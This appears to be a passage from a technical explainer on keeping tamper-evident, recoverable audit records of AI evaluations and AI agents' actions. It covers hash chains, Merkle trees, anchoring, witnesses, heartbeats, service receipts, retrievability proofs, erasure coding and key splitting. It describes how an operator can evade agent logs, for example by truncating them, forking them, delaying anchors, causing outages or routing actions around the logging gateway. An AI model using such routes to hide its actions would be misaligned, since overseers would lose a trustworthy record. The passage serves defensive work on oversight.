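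In their own later comparison, Sommer and colleagues found that CVM-Store was 1.63 times as fast as Rollbaccine on a test modelled on audit logs, with megabytes of data in each write. But CVM-Store would have lost the 100 entries, which Rollbaccine would have recovered.

Two conditions limit what Rollbaccine can recover. First, the program has to mark its important writes by calling fsync. If the audit program never does this, the host can crash the machine before an entry reaches either disk. Rollbaccine doesn't protect against this loss, which isn't a rollback because neither disk ever held the entry.

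The other condition is that some backup survives. Rollbaccine can recover from a fixed number of failures, one in the standard setup, and this limit assumes that machines fail independently. A cloud company that owns both machines can attack both. Rollbaccine would then still detect the rollback but couldn't undo it. Chu and colleagues answer that the customer would know about the attack and could take action against the company, which gives the company a reason not to try. A developer that runs its own machines has much less to fear from this, so at least one copy has to be on a machine the developer doesn't control.

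### Restoring an old version on purpose

People sometimes have good reasons to restore an old copy. If a faulty update to the audit program damages the transcripts on Friday, for example, the auditor may want Thursday's version, but a system that accepts only the highest number will reject it as an attack. CVM-Store lets the trusted party restore the older data by setting the counter service to match it. A regulator would then have to take the trusted party's word that the restoration was honest.

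Burke and colleagues built a system called Rebound that treats restoring an old version as a new event. If the counter stands at 1,000 and the auditor restores version 900, Rebound creates version 1,001 instead of lowering the counter. Version 1,001 has the same contents as version 900 and a note of where they came from. Versions 901 to 1,000 stay in the history.

Rebound keeps three lists to which it can only add: the versions of every file, the named snapshots that someone may restore, and a log of who did what and why. It hashes each list, combines the hashes and seals the result with the counter:

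$$R = \mathrm{Hash}(H_{\text{versions}} \,\|\, H_{\text{snapshots}} \,\|\, H_{\text{log}})$$

To restore a file, a small trusted program called the reference monitor goes through these steps.

1. It logs the request, including who made it and the reason given.
2. It checks that the requester has permission, that the old version is on the current list, and that nobody has barred it from use.
3. It adds a new version with the old contents.
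4. It logs that the restoration is complete, computes a new $R$, and seals that with the next counter value.

The host also stores the list of available versions, so Rebound checks that list against the current $R$ and rejects it if it doesn't match. Without this check, the host could supply an outdated list with a valid old seal and trick the administrator into choosing a version with a known flaw. An administrator can also bar a version permanently, and the entry that bars it becomes part of the sealed history.

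An insider with the right permissions can still restore a misleading version, but can't hide the restoration. If the developer used Rebound to restore the log to entry 900, a regulator with the current history would see the restoration, the account that requested it and the hashes of the later versions. Burke and colleagues suggest that requiring approval from two out of three people could prevent some abuse, but they leave such rules to future work. In the audit, the auditor could be one of the three.

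Burke and colleagues tested Rebound on software releases, where restoring a previous version is routine. It added about 10 seconds to a 220-second build and less than a second to a restoration that took about 20 seconds. Updates are slow for a storage system. Each file took about 0.4 seconds with an empty history and 0.5 to 1 second after the equivalent of 100 releases, compared with about 40 milliseconds for Nimble. They attribute much of this to a software library that limits how often Rebound can seal its state. Rebound would be too slow for an agent writing 200 separately tracked entries a second, but fast enough for an audit that saves its record after each conversation.

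Applications need some changes to use Rebound, and on a CVM it depends on an outside counter or a separate security chip. Rebound also keeps its lists and files on untrusted storage, so the host can still delete them. Even in normal use, an operator can save space by deleting old files and keeping only their entries in the history. Two years later, a regulator could prove that the 500 transcripts had existed, and when, but could not read any of them.

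## How can an outsider tell that a record is missing?

The counters described so far let a running program detect that its own log is out of date. A regulator who asks for the audit record two years later has no such program running and may never have seen the log. The host could hand over a log with entries missing, or provide nothing and claim that the auditor never made a record. To detect either, the regulator needs evidence from outside the host's machines to compare with the host's answer.

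### A log with eight entries

Suppose a program writes eight log entries and numbers them. If the host deletes entry 4 and leaves the others alone, the gap in the numbers is obvious, but anyone who can edit the log can also renumber it. A hash chain makes this harder by putting into each entry a hash of everything before it. The construction is the same as for a CVM's launch digest:

$$h_i = \mathrm{Hash}(h_{i-1} \,\|\, i \,\|\, \text{entry}_i)$$

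Entry 5 contains $h_4$, so if entry 4 is missing, a reader working through the log gets as far as $h_3$ and then finds a value in entry 5 that doesn't follow from $h_3$.

The host can repair the chain only if it can write valid entries. In the audit it can't, because the program in the TEE authenticates each entry with a key that the host doesn't have. But many AI agents run without a TEE, and the company that operates the agent also writes its log. That company can delete entry 4, renumber the later entries and recompute their hashes, so that the seven remaining entries form a valid chain.

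Cutting off the end of the log is easier, and it works even when a TEE wrote the entries. If the host deletes the last two of eight entries, the first six still form an unbroken chain, because no entry refers to a later one. Having the program always finish with a closing entry, such as "test finished, 8 entries", helps a little. A reader who doesn't find one knows the log is incomplete, but the host can blame a crash. The log of an agent that runs for months may not have a natural end.

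A reader can detect that the end of the log is missing only with a later commitment, which here means the number of entries and the latest hash. The outcomes for the eight-entry log are as follows.

| What the reader has | Host deletes entry 4 only | Host deletes entry 4 and recomputes the rest | Host cuts off entries 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the log | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| A commitment to entries 1–6 | Detected | Detected | Missed |
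| A commitment to entries 1–8 | Detected | Detected | Detected |

### Merkle trees

To check one entry against $h_8$, a reader needs the rest of the log as well. That is inconvenient for a long log, and impossible if most of the entries are confidential. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the pairs of hashes, until a single hash called the root remains. If $a_i$ is the hash of entry $i$, then

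$$a_{12} = \mathrm{Hash}(a_1 \,\|\, a_2), \qquad a_{1234} = \mathrm{Hash}(a_{12} \,\|\, a_{34}), \qquad M_8 = \mathrm{Hash}(a_{1234} \,\|\, a_{5678})$$

The root $M_8$ commits to all eight entries. To prove that entry 3 is one of them, the host supplies the entry and an inclusion proof made up of three hashes, $a_4$, $a_{12}$ and $a_{5678}$. The reader combines the entry with these hashes in order and checks that the result is $M_8$. The proof grows slowly with the size of the log, so an entry in a log of 100,000 needs only 17 hashes, or 544 bytes.

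A consistency proof shows that a later log still contains everything in an earlier one. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had six entries, which was $M_6 = \mathrm{Hash}(a_{1234} \,\|\, a_{56})$. The log now has eight entries and a new root. The host supplies $a_{1234}$, $a_{56}$ and $a_{78}$, and the auditor checks that the first two give $M_6$ and that all three together give $M_8$:

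$$M_8 = \mathrm{Hash}\big(a_{1234} \,\|\, \mathrm{Hash}(a_{56} \,\|\, a_{78})\big)$$

If the host had removed or changed any of the first six entries in between, it couldn't find three values that pass both checks. The auditor needs to keep only the old root and the number of entries, and doesn't have to read the log.

### Anchoring the root

Anchoring means publishing the root somewhere the host doesn't control. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a system that does this for AI agents. It records each action in a fixed format, with fields for what the agent proposed, which rules applied, who approved it, what ran and what changed. It links the records in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree over each batch of, say, 100 events. It then joins the batch's root $M_t$ to the previous result:

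$$R_t = \mathrm{Hash}(M_t \,\|\, R_{t-1})$$

Only the 32 bytes of $R_t$ and a pointer to the previous value go to a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. If the operator later deletes a whole batch, the next batch's value won't match anything the operator can produce.

Recording an event with all these layers takes a median of about 48 microseconds, compared with about 20 for a plain text log. Closing a batch and signing its commitment takes about 30 milliseconds, but this happens once every 100 events and can run in the background. Anchoring 100,000 events costs about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation billed in 100 test transactions and priced it using assumed fees, so the actual cost will vary.

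Batch size determines how much the operator can still remove without a trace. At one event per second, a batch of 100 leaves up to 100 seconds of activity without an anchor. Batches of 10 reduce that to 10 seconds but raise the price to about $23. The audit in the running example writes an entry about once a minute, so a batch of 100 would stay open for nearly two hours. Anchoring each of its 1,000 entries separately would be better, and would cost about $2.30 in total at the same rates.

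To test detection, the team edited and deleted events at ten positions in a simulated log of 10,000 events, including the last two. The hash chain alone caught nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing the final event for the reason given above. Adding the Merkle tree caught all twenty changes, because the system had already stored each event's hash when it closed the batch. There were no false alarms. The tests left these stored hashes in place. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that if an attacker takes over the machine and cuts off the end of the log, only copies kept elsewhere can reveal it.

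A blockchain isn't the only place for an anchor. The same paper compares it with three alternatives.

| Where the commitment goes | Whom the reader must trust | Do the parties have to agree on it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| A digest signed by the operator | Whoever holds the signing key | Yes |
| A transparency log | The log's operator | Yes |
| A timestamping authority | The authority | Yes |
| A public blockchain | That the blockchain keeps running | No |

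Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a blockchain worthwhile when two organisations have a dispute and did not choose a neutral party in advance. They say a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler for parties who already have an agreed auditor, as the parties in the example do. The auditor could also email the regulator the root on the day of the test, which would be enough if the regulator kept the message.

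### Witnesses who compare roots

Whoever runs a log can also keep two versions of it. The auditor might see all eight entries, while the regulator sees a version without entry 4. Each version has a valid chain and its own root, so neither reader notices anything wrong until they compare roots. In the Flight Recorder tests, the chain and the Merkle tree detected none of these forked logs, but anchoring detected all of them because the forks' roots didn't match the published ones.

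Witnesses provide the same protection for a transparency log. They are independent organisations that sign each new root. A witness remembers the last root it signed and asks for a consistency proof before signing the next one. If a reader accepts only roots with enough witness signatures, the log's operator can't show different histories to different people unless the witnesses cooperate. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) uses such witnesses in an open-source system for recording agent runs. Anyone who kept an old root can then prove that a run has disappeared from the log, but this doesn't protect a run that never entered it.

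### Heartbeats and challenges

A commitment only helps if it leaves the machine before the host cuts the connection. The program can therefore send a heartbeat, which is a commitment to the log made at fixed intervals even when nothing has happened, so that a missing one alerts the auditor. Each heartbeat includes the number of entries and the latest root. If heartbeats are due every ten minutes and the last one arrives at 14:20, the auditor knows by 14:30 that something is wrong and that the gap begins after 14:20. The auditor has to use a separate clock, because the host can give a CVM the wrong time.

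Someone also has to be watching for anchors when they are due. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that an operator may delay anchoring on purpose, which would give it time to decide what to commit to. A watcher who expects an anchor every few minutes would notice the delay, but someone who first looks at the blockchain two years later might be too late to learn why it happened.

An outsider can also ask for the log at unpredictable times. *CUSTOS* (Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues, 2020) describes a design of this kind for company networks, where intruders often delete system logs to cover their tracks. Custos passes every log event into an Intel SGX enclave, which adds it to a running hash. The enclave signs the hash only when an auditor sends a challenge. Because it signs so rarely, Custos can handle over a million events per second, compared with at most 1,266 for an earlier TEE-based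 design on the same hardware. It slows demanding programs by 2–7%.

If the machine doesn't respond within a set time, the auditor alerts an administrator, so an intruder who deletes the log sets off the alarm. An intruder who kills the logging program can also be detected. During a normal shutdown, the enclave signs the last block of events and seals its state together with a hardware counter. A forced kill skips this step, so the saved state no longer matches the counter and the program reports an error when it restarts. A power cut would also skip it, so the error alone doesn't prove an attack.

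In one version of Custos, the machines on a network challenge one another at random and keep copies of one another's logs. An intruder who wants to hide a block of events has to hope that only other compromised machines ask for it. With 100 possible auditors, 50 of them compromised, and four copies of each block, the probability of this is

$$\frac{50}{100} \cdot \frac{49}{99} \cdot \frac{48}{98} \cdot \frac{47}{97} \approx 5.9\%$$

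This calculation assumes that the intruder controls only some of the machines. A host controls all of its own machines, so at least one challenger must belong to someone else.

### Events that never reached the log

None of these methods reveals an event that nobody recorded. If an agent sends a payment through a connection that bypasses the logging program, the log will have no gap, and its hashes and anchor will still verify even though the payment is missing. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. They suggest that running the gateway for the agent's tools in an attested TEE would make it harder to bypass, but they leave this to future work. The supervisor in Omega is a gateway of this kind.

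Events often go missing even without an attacker. Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested NovaFabric on ten scenarios in which AI agents decide whether to release software. For each scenario, he listed in advance the kinds of evidence that a full record should contain, such as model calls, network traffic and human approvals. The records contained 65.2% of the listed kinds on average, and between 50% and 83% in individual scenarios.

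He warns against reading this as a loss of 34.8% of the events. The lists include kinds of evidence that NovaFabric can't record yet, such as commands an agent runs outside the monitored program. The score doesn't separate these from evidence that NovaFabric could have recorded but dropped. Where he could work out how many calls to expect, NovaFabric recorded all of them, 130 model calls and 430 calls made through a common tool protocol.

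The lists did expose a serious fault in an earlier version, where the records of network calls, file changes and human approvals were empty in every run and the software reported no error. In a separate test, a server connected to a database with no tables confirmed 41,774 uploads as successful but wrote no database entry for any of them. A regulator who searched that database would have found nothing, although nobody had deleted or withheld anything.

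NovaFabric's design also allows some gaps. Recording must never delay the agent, so when the recording buffer is full, the system drops events or replaces them with summaries. Holding up each action until its log entry is safe would clearly give better evidence, but a company whose agents serve customers may not accept the delays.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili found the empty records because he had a separate list of what should be there. An audit has such a list from the start. The auditor chose 500 questions before the test, and their hash is part of the signed result, so a later reader can check that there are 500 transcripts. If 60 conversations crashed and the program logged only the other 440, the reader would see that 60 were missing. But an AI agent chooses its own steps, so there is usually no list to compare its log with.

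### Receipts from the other party

For agents, part of such a list can come from the services they use. When an agent pays a supplier, the bank also has a record of the payment, which the agent's operator can't delete. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol called Sello in which these services issue receipts.

1. The agent's owner gives it a signed token that authorises it to act and contains the owner's public encryption key.
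2. The agent presents the token to a service, such as a bank. The service checks the token and carries out or refuses the request.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of what it received and returned. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, then signs it with its own key.
4. The service publishes the encrypted receipt in a transparency log with witnesses.
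5. The owner searches that log for receipts that carry a hash of the token, checks the signatures and decrypts them.

If an operator cut the power to keep a forbidden payment out of the agent's own log, the bank's receipt would still be in the public log, and the owner could see that the agent's log is missing the payment. The operator can't forge or alter a receipt because it doesn't have the bank's signing key. If someone steals that key, a receipt's validity depends on the date it entered the public log, since a thief could write any date into the receipt itself.

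Creating a receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds, and checking one takes about 0.28. Figuera measured this on a laptop with a simulated log, so the figures exclude the time needed to reach a real log. The larger obstacle is that services have no reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts current adoption at zero. Receipts also don't cover anything an agent does without calling a participating service, so an empty list may mean either that the agent was idle or that it acted without calling one. Figuera mentions compulsory heartbeat receipts as a possible remedy but doesn't specify how they would work.

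Receipts also raise the question of missing records a second time, because the owner depends on whoever runs the log to return all of them. If the log contains twenty matching receipts and its operator returns ten, all ten pass every check. An inclusion proof shows that a receipt is in the log, but says nothing about the receipts that the operator left out. Figuera gives three remedies:

- The log's operator could sign a statement that the answer is complete up to a certain log size, so that an omission would be provable if it came to light.
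- The owner could download the entire log and search it, which is expensive but leaves the operator no chance to omit anything from the search results.
- Services could send each receipt to several logs, so that one dishonest operator couldn't hide it.

The auditor in the running example gains less from receipts, because the test runs inside a TEE and uses no outside services. But the same principle applies if the auditor's own computer receives the hash of each entry as the program writes it, because the auditor then has a list that the host can't edit.

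### Does the host still have the data?

Bindschaedler and colleagues say that an anchor in their system proves that a log existed but can't restore its contents if every copy is lost. An auditor who doesn't want to find out two years later that the data is gone has to check in the meantime that the host still has it.

The simplest way to check an audit record of a few megabytes is to download all of it every month and compare its hash, which also leaves the auditor with a copy. Downloading is less practical for a terabyte of encrypted weights, so researchers have developed ways to check a large file without transferring it. The first two well-known schemes appeared in 2007, in *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues) and *PORs* (Juels and Kaliski), short for "proofs of retrievability".

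Juels and Kaliski begin with a basic method. Before handing over the file, the auditor chooses a secret key, hashes the key and the file together, and keeps the hash. Later, the auditor reveals the key and asks the host for the same hash. The host couldn't have calculated it before learning the key, so a correct answer shows that it still has the file. Each key works only once, but 24 keys would be enough for monthly checks over two years. The disadvantage is that the host has to read the entire file for every check.

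Spot checks avoid this. The auditor divides the file into blocks and challenges the host on a few of them, chosen at random each time. If the host has lost a fraction $f$ of the blocks and the auditor checks $c$ of them, the probability of finding a missing one is about

$$1 - (1 - f)^c$$

If the host has lost 1% of a file's blocks, the chance that 460 randomly chosen challenges will detect the loss is $1 - 0.99^{460}$, or about 99%. This chance doesn't depend on the file's size, so 460 challenges work as well for a terabyte as for a megabyte. With 4-kilobyte blocks, the host would read less than 2 megabytes to answer them all.

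The auditor also needs a way to recognise correct answers without keeping the file. In Juels and Kaliski's scheme, the auditor hides random check blocks, called sentinels, among the encrypted data and later asks for some of them. The host can't tell sentinels from ordinary blocks, so it can't keep only the sentinels. The auditor can use each sentinel only once. The other scheme, in the journal version by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, instead stores a small tag with each block. The host combines the requested blocks and tags into one short proof, and the auditor can repeat the check as often as necessary. In one variant, anyone, including a regulator, could check the proof without the auditor's secret key. *Compact Proofs of Retrievability*, by Shacham and Waters, later gave the first schemes with full security proofs in Juels and Kaliski's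 model.

### One missing record in 100,000

Spot checks are good at catching a host that has thrown away a lot of data to save space, but they are likely to miss the deletion of a single embarrassing transcript. If one record in 100,000 is missing, an auditor who checks 460 at random has only about a 0.5% chance of discovering the loss. To be 99% sure of finding it, the auditor would have to check 99,000 records, which is hardly better than downloading them all.

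The solution is to add redundancy before storing the file. An error-correcting code adds extra blocks from which a reader can rebuild missing ones. Suppose the code can repair the file as long as no more than 10% of the blocks are missing. A host that deletes one block achieves nothing, because the reader can recover it from the others. To do permanent damage, the host has to delete more than 10%, and 100 challenges would detect that with a probability of over 99.99%:

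$$1 - 0.9^{100} \approx 0.99997$$

The encoding must also hide which blocks can replace one another. Otherwise, the host could delete a small group of related blocks and destroy part of the file with little risk of detection. Juels and Kaliski estimate that a typical file grows by about 15%, mostly because of the code. Ateniese and colleagues calculate that this kind of encoding, with reasonable settings, reduces the chance of a successful attack from about one in 100 to one in 10 billion.

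The auditor should therefore encode all 500 transcripts together as one file. If the host stores them as 500 separate files and knows which is which, it can delete one entirely, and redundancy within the other 499 won't restore it.

Passing a challenge shows only that the host could have returned the data at that moment. Juels and Kaliski point out that a host can prove it has a file and still refuse to release it.

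### What a missing answer proves

A regulator who asks for the record may get no answer, or be told that the file doesn't exist. This proves nothing if nobody outside the host holds a commitment to the record, because the record may never have existed. If the auditor anchored the signed result on the day of the test, the host can't later deny that the test took place or substitute a different result. If the host also passed a challenge on 1 June and failed one on 1 July, the problem arose between those dates.

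This evidence still doesn't show whether the host deleted the record, is withholding it or lost it by accident. Ateniese and colleagues count any failure to answer as data loss, which they note may be malicious or accidental. They also mention motives unrelated to the contents. A storage company may hide an accidental loss to protect its reputation, or discard files that customers rarely read to resell the space. Of these explanations, only withholding is easy to confirm later. If the record turns up after a court order, the host either had it all along or had a backup that it could have used earlier.

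For the other two explanations, an investigator has to look beyond the single record. Suppose a developer stores 20 audit records, 5 of them with bad results, and exactly two records disappear, both with bad results. If accidents strike records at random, the probability of this is

$$\frac{5}{20} \cdot \frac{4}{19} \approx 5\%$$

That is suspicious but far from conclusive, and courts have their own rules about what to infer from missing evidence. The circumstances of the loss may reveal more. Hundreds of government systems went offline at the same time after the fire in Daejeon, so the loss of any one file needed no special explanation. An accident is much harder to believe if one audit record disappears from a disk that still returns every other customer's files.

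## How can a record survive a host that deletes it?

An auditor can detect that a record is missing and still be unable to recover it. Rollbaccine, a system from Chu and colleagues, can restore lost data only if a backup survives, and a host that controls every machine can keep any backup from surviving. The auditor therefore has to ensure that the host never has the only copy.

Encryption makes it easier to store copies outside the host. Anyone who stored a plain transcript could read it, which rules out most outsiders. If the program in the TEE encrypts the transcripts first, the auditor can give copies to a rival cloud company, a university library or a law firm without showing them the questions. The authentication tag and the anchored hash would reveal any change to a copy. A holder without the key could do no worse than lose the copy or refuse to return it.

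Each copy should contain everything a later reader needs. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that this includes the Merkle proofs and decryption keys, which the parties must arrange to supply separately from the anchor. In the audit, each package would contain the encrypted transcripts, the scores, the challenge, the component hashes, the attestation report with its certificates, and any Merkle proofs. A single missing hash can make the chip's signature impossible to check, so it is safest to keep all of this in one file and handle the decryption keys separately.

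### Full copies and coded pieces

The simplest method is to keep full copies with several holders. If each of three holders has an independent 5% chance of losing its copy within two years, the chance that all three lose their copies is $0.05^3$, or 0.0125%. This takes three times the storage of a single copy.

Erasure coding protects a file well and takes less storage than keeping full copies. In the smallest example, the auditor cuts a file into halves $A$ and $B$ and makes a third piece, $A \oplus B$, by comparing the halves bit by bit and writing a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they match. Anyone with two of the three pieces can calculate the missing one, and the three pieces together take up 1.5 times as much storage as the original file.

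To spread a file over five holders so that any three are enough, the auditor can take three numbers from the file at a time and treat them as the coefficients of a curve:

$$f(x) = a_0 + a_1 x + a_2 x^2$$

The five holders receive $f(1)$, $f(2)$, $f(3)$, $f(4)$ and $f(5)$. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can recover the original numbers. (Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which the values don't grow.) Each piece is a third of the size of the file, so five pieces take up 1.67 times the storage. The file is gone only if three or more pieces are lost:

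$$10 \cdot 0.05^3 \cdot 0.95^2 + 5 \cdot 0.05^4 \cdot 0.95 + 0.05^5 \approx 0.12\%$$

| Arrangement | Storage | Chance of losing the record |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1 | 5% |
| Five pieces, any three suffice | 1.67 | 0.12% |
| Two full copies | 2 | 0.25% |
| Five pieces, any two suffice | 2.5 | 0.003% |
| Three full copies | 3 | 0.0125% |

Coding is more efficient than full copies in every row of this table, but a regulator with a full copy can read the record without help, while one with a single coded piece needs two others. A wrong piece also spoils the reconstruction, so the auditor should keep a hash of each piece as well as of the whole file.

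Replacing lost copies promptly helps even more than adding copies. Suppose the auditor checks the three full copies every month, by downloading them or with a proof of retrievability, and replaces any that are missing. The record is then lost only if all three disappear in the same month. If the 5% risk is spread evenly over 24 months, the chance of that is about

$$24 \cdot \left(\frac{0.05}{24}\right)^3 \approx 0.00002\%$$

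This is 576 times lower than without the checks.

### When several copies count as one

These figures assume that each loss has nothing to do with the others. Now suppose all three copies are in one cloud company's data centres, and there is a 1% chance that the company deletes everything the customer has stored. The chance of losing the record is then

$$0.01 + 0.99 \cdot 0.05^3 \approx 1.01\%$$

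This is about 80 times the figure for independent holders, and ten more copies at the same company would hardly lower it. UniSuper's two zones at Google failed together in this way.

Copies can share weaknesses even when different companies hold them.

| What the copies share | An event that could remove them all |
|---|---|
| Company | A management decision, a bankruptcy or a faulty deletion tool |
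| Administrator account | A stolen password, a dishonest employee or an unpaid bill |
| Jurisdiction | A court order or a government seizure |
| Hardware maker | A firmware fault that damages every drive of one model |
| Software | An update that corrupts every copy in the same way |

It would be reasonable to keep one copy of the audit record on the auditor's own equipment, one in the regulator's archive and one with a storage company in another country, each under a separate account. The three holders would have different interests, which matters more than the number of copies if the danger is deliberate deletion. A contract with two storage companies isn't enough if both rent their disks from the same cloud, or if the developer pays for both accounts and could close them.

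### Releasing a result only after outsiders have the record

A nightly copy doesn't protect conversations that took place since the last transfer, because the host could cut the power before the next one. To close this gap, the program can wait to continue until an outside party has the latest entry.

1. The program encrypts the new log entry and sends it to three outside log keepers, with its number and the latest hash of the log.
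2. Each keeper saves the entry on its own disk and returns a signed acknowledgement of that number and hash.
3. The program checks the signatures against public keys built into its own code. The launch digest covers those keys, so the host can't replace the keepers with impostors.
4. When two keepers have acknowledged the entry, the program starts the next conversation or, at the end, releases the score.

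This extends the receipt for the final score, described earlier, to every log entry. The host can still block the messages and stop the test, but the keepers will still have every entry they have acknowledged. An agent's payments can wait until the keepers acknowledge the log entry, as they could wait for CVM-Store's counter service. The keepers hold the entry itself, while the counter service confirmed only that it existed.

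Under this rule, the service stops whenever logging fails. If the program needs all three keepers and each works 99.9% of the time, it would stop for about 26 hours a year, as in the earlier key-service example. If any two are enough, and their failures are independent, that falls to less than two minutes a year. If an operator lets the agent continue without a log during an outage, a host could hide an action by causing an outage first. A safer exception to the rule would allow harmless actions, such as reading a public web page, and hold back payments and deletions.

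The waiting time depends on how often the program writes. If an acknowledgement takes 50 milliseconds, the audit's 1,000 entries add less than a minute to a 19-hour test. An agent that writes often would have to group its entries or wait only before important actions, as with CVM-Store.

### HardLog

An intruder who takes over the operating system of a company computer can delete the logs of the break-in. In *HARDLOG*, Ahmad, Lee and Peinado cite a finding that investigators discovered signs of log tampering in 72% of the attacks they examined. Sending every entry to another machine immediately would prevent this, but a busy computer can produce hundreds of thousands of entries a second, and small messages are inefficient. On one connection the researchers tested, data moved up to 78 times as fast in one-megabyte blocks as in 512-byte blocks. Most logging systems therefore collect entries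 for some time, often tens of seconds, before sending them, and an intruder can delete them during that time.

HardLog adds a separate storage device to the computer. The device accepts new entries but deletes old ones only on a signed command from a remote administrator. The prototype is a small circuit board and a solid-state drive, connected by USB, and its parts cost $120.

HardLog classes 11 system calls (a program's requests to the operating system) as critical because attackers often use them to take control, for example by starting a program or changing permissions. The computer doesn't carry out a critical call until the device confirms that it has the log entry for that call and all earlier entries. For 33 other, more common calls, such as reading a file, the computer continues without waiting and sends the entry shortly afterwards.

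The delay for these common calls has an upper limit. If $t$ is the time needed to send a full buffer of entries and $c$ is a small fixed delay, the longest wait is

$$2t + c$$

The factor of two accounts for an entry that arrives just after the computer has started sending the previous buffer. With a one-megabyte buffer, $t$ is about 6 milliseconds, and the longest delay Ahmad and colleagues measured was just under 15 milliseconds. HardLog slowed a set of ordinary programs, including a web browser and several databases, by 6.3% on average.

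### OmniLog

*Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* (Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) identifies two weaknesses in this approach. A simple attack on the researchers' own computer took about 5 milliseconds, so an intruder could delete entries within HardLog's 15-millisecond window. The larger problem was that the usual rules for choosing what to log left out most of the evidence. The researchers compared seven sets of rules with 164 published attacks on operating systems. The best set, which HardLog and other academic systems use, covered an average of 15.4% of the system calls in an attack. Five of the seven sets recorded nothing for more than 40% of the attacks.

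The OmniLog system records every system call before the computer carries it out. To make this fast enough, it first copies the entry into a part of memory that the operating system can't reach, and writes it to a protected drive later. It also stores entries in a compact form that takes about a fifth of the usual space. The average slowdown was 3.2% on an Arm computer and 3.6% on an x86 one, compared with about 29% for Linux's standard logging system when it recorded every call. Programs that make unusually many calls, such as the database SQLite, slowed down more.

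When the log storage is full, both systems stop the computer until the administrator retrieves the old entries. An intruder therefore can't erase evidence by flooding the log, but can stop the computer that way.

Neither HardLog nor OmniLog would protect the audit record from a hostile host. An owner could unplug and destroy HardLog's device, which sits in the same building as the computer, and Ahmad and colleagues exclude physical attacks. The administrator's connection to the device also passes through the computer, so an intruder who controls the computer can block it until someone repairs the machine. OmniLog relies on trustworthy hardware and administrators. It saves its memory buffer when software requests a shutdown, but someone who cut the power could destroy whatever was still there. In the x86 version, the buffer is 128 megabytes and holds nearly two million entries of 68 bytes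 each.

Gandhi and colleagues also explain that OmniLog can't run on AMD's SEV or Intel's SGX and TDX because these leave the host in control of storage and power. An audit program inside a CVM can follow OmniLog's rule of logging an event before allowing it, but it has to send the log to a machine run by someone other than the host, which takes longer.

### Splitting the key

An encrypted copy is useless if the only key is lost. Giving the key to everyone who holds a copy would prevent that, but each of them could then read the transcripts. Threshold secret sharing avoids both problems by splitting the key into $n$ shares. Any $k$ shares can recover the key, and fewer than $k$ reveal nothing about it.

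It uses the same kind of curve as erasure coding, with the secret as the first coefficient and random numbers as the others. For $k = 2$, the curve is a straight line. Take a secret of 7 and a random slope of 3, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 11:

$$f(x) = 7 + 3x \pmod{11}, \qquad f(1) = 10, \quad f(2) = 2, \quad f(3) = 5$$

Two holders who combine their shares can draw the line and read off the secret, $f(0) = 7$. One holder who knows only that $f(1) = 10$ learns nothing about the secret, because every possible secret fits exactly one line through that point. A real key is a much larger number, but the method is the same.

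Choosing $k$ means balancing the risk of losing the key against the risk of leaking it. The table assumes five holders, each with an independent 5% chance of losing a share and a 5% chance of misusing or leaking it.

| Shares needed, out of five | Chance that too few survive | Chance that enough leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
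| 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |

Independence is even less realistic here than for storage, because people who misuse shares tend to do it together. It is therefore better to ask which holders might cooperate. To withstand $c$ holders who collude and $r$ who refuse to help, the auditor needs

$$k = c + 1, \qquad n = c + r + 1$$

In the audit, the developer and the host are the most obvious parties to suspect. Suppose they hold two of five shares between them, the auditor, the regulator and a university hold the other three, and any three shares are enough to open the record. The developer and the host can't read the questions on their own, and they can't stop the other three from opening the record.

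The program in the TEE should create the key, split it and encrypt each share to its holder, so that nobody has the whole key during the test. It should also not seal the key to the chip, so that the holders can later open the record on any computer, even if the original server has been destroyed.

### Signal's key recovery across three clouds

The messaging service Signal built a system of this kind for people who lose their phones. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes its third version, SVR3, which lets users recover the key to their encrypted backup with a PIN. SVR3 splits the information needed to recover the key across three kinds of TEE at three companies: Intel SGX on Microsoft's cloud, AMD SEV-SNP on Google's and Nitro on Amazon's.

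SVR3 splits a user's secret among three systems, and an attacker has to break all three to get it. Someone who has broken only two still has to guess the user's PIN, and the third system deletes its part after a fixed number of attempts. This is much stronger than relying on one company or one chip. The servers cost a quarter of a cent per user per year, and recovering a key takes 365 milliseconds. By July 2024, Signal had deployed part of SVR3 to millions of users and was still introducing the complete version.

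Under this arrangement, a user also can't recover the key unless all three clouds cooperate. If each had a 1% chance of failing permanently, the chance of losing the key would be about 3%, compared with 0.03% if any two were enough. Signal made this choice deliberately, and states in its code's documentation that it would discard every secret in the system rather than expose one. SVR3 keeps users' secrets only in the TEEs' memory, copied across several machines in each cloud, so a cloud company that shut down all of those machines would erase its part of every secret.

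Signal can tolerate this because a working phone still has the secret. If one cloud fails, most phones can create a new backup, and Connell and colleagues note that the failure affects only people who lose their phones before then. An auditor who kept the original key would be in a similar position, but two years later the auditor may have closed down. A three-out-of-three arrangement would then let any one of the companies make the record unreadable, so an audit record needs a lower threshold than a private message history.

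### Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework

The Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) is open-source software from Microsoft for organisations that want to share a service without fully trusting one another or the cloud company. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of machines, called nodes, that run the same program in SGX enclaves and keep copies of one append-only ledger. Microsoft uses CCF for its Azure Confidential Ledger service.

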